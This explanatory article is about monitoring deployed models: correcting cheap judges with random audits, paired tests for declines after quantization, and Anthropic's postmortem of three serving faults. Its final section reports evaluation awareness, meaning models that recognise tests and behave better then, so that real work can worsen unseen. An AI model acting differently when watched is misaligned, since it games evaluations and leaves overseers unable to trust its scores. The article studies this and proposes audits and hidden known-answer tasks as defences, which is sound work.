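Suppose the error predictor flags trips on which the robot shakes, because shaking and bad trips were correlated in the calibration data. The company then sends the robot to a district with cobbled streets, where it shakes more but does its job as well as before. Flags rise from 10% to 20% of trips, and the extra flags are all false. The monitor still subtracts only 2%, estimates that at least 18% of trips are bad, and raises an alarm, although the true share is still 12%. The operator would see the same flags if the extra flagged trips had all gone badly.

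The monitor can also miss real harm even when the assumption holds. If the robot starts to carry more fragile goods, bad trips might rise from 12% to 22% without any extra shaking. The assumption would still hold, but the flags would stay at 10%, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on their own labeled data. It held in about half the cases, and in the others the excess was often below one percentage point. An excess that small rarely matters because the test's margins are larger. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% error level, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 4 points, and the test applies it twice. But these results come from particular datasets and shifts, and an operator without labels cannot tell whether a new shift resembles them.

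### Correcting a cheap judge with a few audits

Checking a few of the flagged trips would prevent the confusion over the cobbled streets. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, describes a monitor based on such checks. The monitor uses predictions for most cases, true labels for a small random sample, and a correction for the difference between them.

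Suppose an automatic judge reviews 10,000 of an agent's answers and reports that 10% are failures. People audit another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge reports failures in 8% of these, but people find them in 14%. The judge's figure was too low by 6 points on the audited answers, so the corrected estimate for all answers is

10% + (14% − 8%) = 16%

The estimate is higher than the 14% that people found because the judge reported a lower failure rate in the audited sample than elsewhere. The sample was therefore probably a little easier than average, and the correction allows for that.

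The correction can also make the estimate more precise. With 200 audits alone, the standard error of the failure rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If people agree with every failure the judge reported in the sample and find others it missed, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Without the judge, reaching that precision would take about 410 audits.

A bad judge makes matters worse, however. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with people's, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, and the operator would do better to ignore the judge. The general formula therefore includes a weight, η:

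estimate = η × J_unaudited + H_audited − η × J_audited

J is the failure rate according to the judge, and H is the rate according to people. With η = 1 this is the calculation above, and with η = 0 it uses only the audits. The best weight is

η* = Cov(h, j) / [(1 + n/N) Var(j)]

where h and j are the human and automatic verdicts on a single case, n is the number of audited cases and N the number of unaudited ones. The covariance in the numerator grows as the judge and the people agree more often. The monitor estimates this weight from recent data, and must do so before it sees the new cases, since a weight chosen to suit those cases could bias the result.

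### Why a small number of true labels replaces the assumption

The operator picks the audited cases at random, so the judge's estimated failure rate is the same on average for audited and unaudited cases. The two terms that contain η therefore cancel on average, leaving the true failure rate. This is true for any judge, including one that a shift has made much worse.

On the cobbled streets, the error predictor would flag 20% of trips both inside and outside the audited sample. People would find that 12% of the audited trips were bad, so the estimate would be 20% + (12% − 20%) = 12%. With the fragile goods, the estimate would be 10% + (22% − 10%) = 22%. A real sample would add some random error to both estimates, but the audits measure the predictor's mistakes under the new conditions, so nobody has to assume that the mistakes are the same as before.

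The audits must continue throughout deployment, reach correct verdicts, and cover a random sample of trips. If only dissatisfied customers fill in a form, the trips they report will be worse than the rest, and the correction will make the robot look worse than it is.

The number of audits needed depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true scores. With the best weight on the judge's scores, and many more unaudited cases than audited ones, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from audits alone. For the same precision, a correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of audits by a quarter, and 0.9 reduces it by about four fifths.

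The delivery company audited 5% of its trips, or two a day, so it needed 12.5 days to score 25. Suppose a program could predict each trip's return from the robot's log, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual returns. About ten audits would then give the same precision as 25, and the wait would fall to five days. If a fault weakened the correlation, the estimate would be less precise but still right on average.

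### How much time the predictions saved

The monitor applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the corrected estimates, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment stays below a chosen limit. In the experiments, each time step had one case with a true label and 15 without.

The first experiment gradually added noise to a small classifier's images, while a larger network predicted the labels. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm before the experiment ended. When the classifier's own confidence replaced the larger network's predictions, and the loss measured how far that confidence was from the truth, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

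In the second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several standard tests. From step 200 it received harder questions, and its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Another language model acted as the judge by answering the same questions, and its answers served as the predicted labels. With the true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tried five judges, first with η fixed at 1 and then with the weight estimated from recent data:

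| Judge | Average alarm step, fixed weight | Average alarm step, estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best judge shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. Since each step used one true label, this saved about 80 true labels but used roughly 6,750 automatic labels by the time of the alarm. The weakest judge saved almost no true labels with the fixed weight.

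Part of the reason is that the correction widens the range of possible estimates. A single failure rate lies between 0 and 1, but with η = 1 the estimate for one step can be anywhere from −1 to 2. The confidence sequence must allow for this wider range, which slows detection. A judge therefore helps only if it reduces the variance enough to offset this slowdown.

Most of these experiments allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm over the whole run, which few operators would accept. A limit of 5% would lengthen the delays for every method. Neither experiment involved a reinforcement learning agent, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues list robotics as future work. As with the earlier methods with guarantees, an operator could treat each episode as a case and its rescaled return as the loss.

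### Re-testing on tasks with known answers

An operator who cannot audit real cases can retest the agent on old tasks. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, an Amazon study by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), shows how to compare two sets of results on the same tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether methods that make language models cheaper to run, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), also make them less accurate.

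Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after a change. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 78% because 40 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right. If an analyst treats the two runs as independent samples, the 2-point fall has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a p-value of about 0.27, which is little evidence of a decline.

But both runs used the same questions. Most of the uncertainty in each accuracy figure comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and this affects both runs equally. McNemar's test (1947) therefore uses only the 60 answers that changed. If the model is as good as before, each of these was equally likely to get better or worse, like a fair coin toss. Sixty tosses split 40 to 20 or more unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

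Both p-values count a change in either direction. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test that counts only declines, which halves the p-values to about 0.007 and 0.14.

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the fall, d, and on the share of answers that change, f. At the 5% level, a one-sided test with 80% power needs about

n = 2.487² × f/d²

questions, where 2.487 again combines the significance level and the power. If 6% of answers change, a fall of 2 points takes about 930 questions. A fall of 0.3 points with 4.2% of answers changing takes about 29,000.

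Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong use compute but add little evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and its result never varied on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions nearly halved the test, but the remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the answers that changed under two kinds of quantization.

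The same idea works for returns. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for scores other than right and wrong. The test randomly swaps each task's "before" and "after" scores and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. Suppose the delivery robot repeats 25 routes, and the route accounts for 90% of the variance in its returns. A paired test would detect a loss of 2 points about 72% of the time, compared with 17% for an unpaired test, according to the bell-curve approximation.

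### Small declines in compressed language models

Kübler and colleagues ran six standard tests, with 25,282 questions in total, on several versions of each model. For the largest model they left out one test, which reduced the total to 20,282. These are some of the results:

| Model and change | Change in accuracy, in points | Answers that changed | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run again unchanged | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
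| Llama 3.1 8B, on different hardware | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit version | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

Some answers changed even when the researchers reran the same model on the same machines with deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round numbers, so small differences in the order of calculation can lead to a different word. A developer who raised an alarm whenever an old answer changed would therefore get false alarms from an unchanged model.

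Fixed limits also led to wrong conclusions. A rule that ignored falls of less than 2 points would have missed every decline in the table. A rule that rejected any version with more than 5% of its answers changed would have rejected the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy had not fallen.

The evidence is weakest for the smallest decline. Kübler and colleagues calculated three p-values for each version, each combining the six tests in a different way, and counted a decline as significant if any p-value was below 0.05. By Bonferroni's argument, this rule can raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time. For the decline of 0.29 points, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. To keep the false alarm rate to at most 5%, one of them would have to be below 0.017. The declines of 0.79 points or more in the table would easily meet this stricter threshold.

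### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a decline in performance that routine tests missed. In August 2025, users of Claude, the company's family of language models, began to report worse answers. Three faults in the software and servers that ran the models caused the decline.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

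The second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third arose when a change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler error. This error sometimes excluded the most probable next word, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, and began fixing the faults in early September. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mix of faults produced reports that seemed contradictory.

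The first fault was hard to detect at the start, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the requests it affected. It affected 0.8% of requests then, so overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.16 points. If 1.5% of answers changed, a paired test would have needed about 36,000 questions to detect that loss with 80% power. Once the fault affected 16% of requests, the loss would have been 3.2 points, and if 5% of answers changed, about 300 questions would have been enough.

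Even a large test could have missed the fault. A test on a separate copy of the model would have bypassed the faulty routing. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, and a thousand test questions in one long conversation could all have gone to a healthy server. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

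Re-testing works well for faults like these, which change how the system answers a fixed question, but it cannot detect a change in what users ask. Similarly, running a delivery robot through the same test course every week can reveal a worn wheel but not a new kind of obstacle on its delivery route.

### Models that recognise a test

Re-testing also relies on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in normal use. Recent language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early example from 2025. The model showed this awareness in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, for instance by telling the auditor that it suspected a test, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition,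 bad behaviour became more common in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier versions of Claude.

By late 2026 the problem had grown. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and gave evaluation awareness as one reason for caution. The later system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

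Most of this evidence concerns tests of whether a model behaves acceptably. Test awareness probably matters less for the faults in Claude's servers, since a model cannot avoid a routing error by trying harder. It matters more for an agent that might take forbidden shortcuts or do careless work. If such an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its test scores can stay the same while its real work gets worse. A paired comparison does not reveal this decline, because both sets of scores come from tests.

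Random audits of real work largely avoid this problem. The operator decides whether to check a task after the agent has finished it, so the audited cases look no different from the others. Auditors still have to judge the work correctly.

Where auditors cannot see the result, the operator can hide tasks with known answers among the real ones. Similarly, a phone transmits a few symbols that the base station already knows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues used such symbols as the true labels in another experiment, with one known symbol for every 32 unknown ones. The delivery company could occasionally send a parcel of its own that looks like the others but contains a shock recorder. This would measure unreported damage, provided that these parcels went to the same mix of addresses as customers' parcels.
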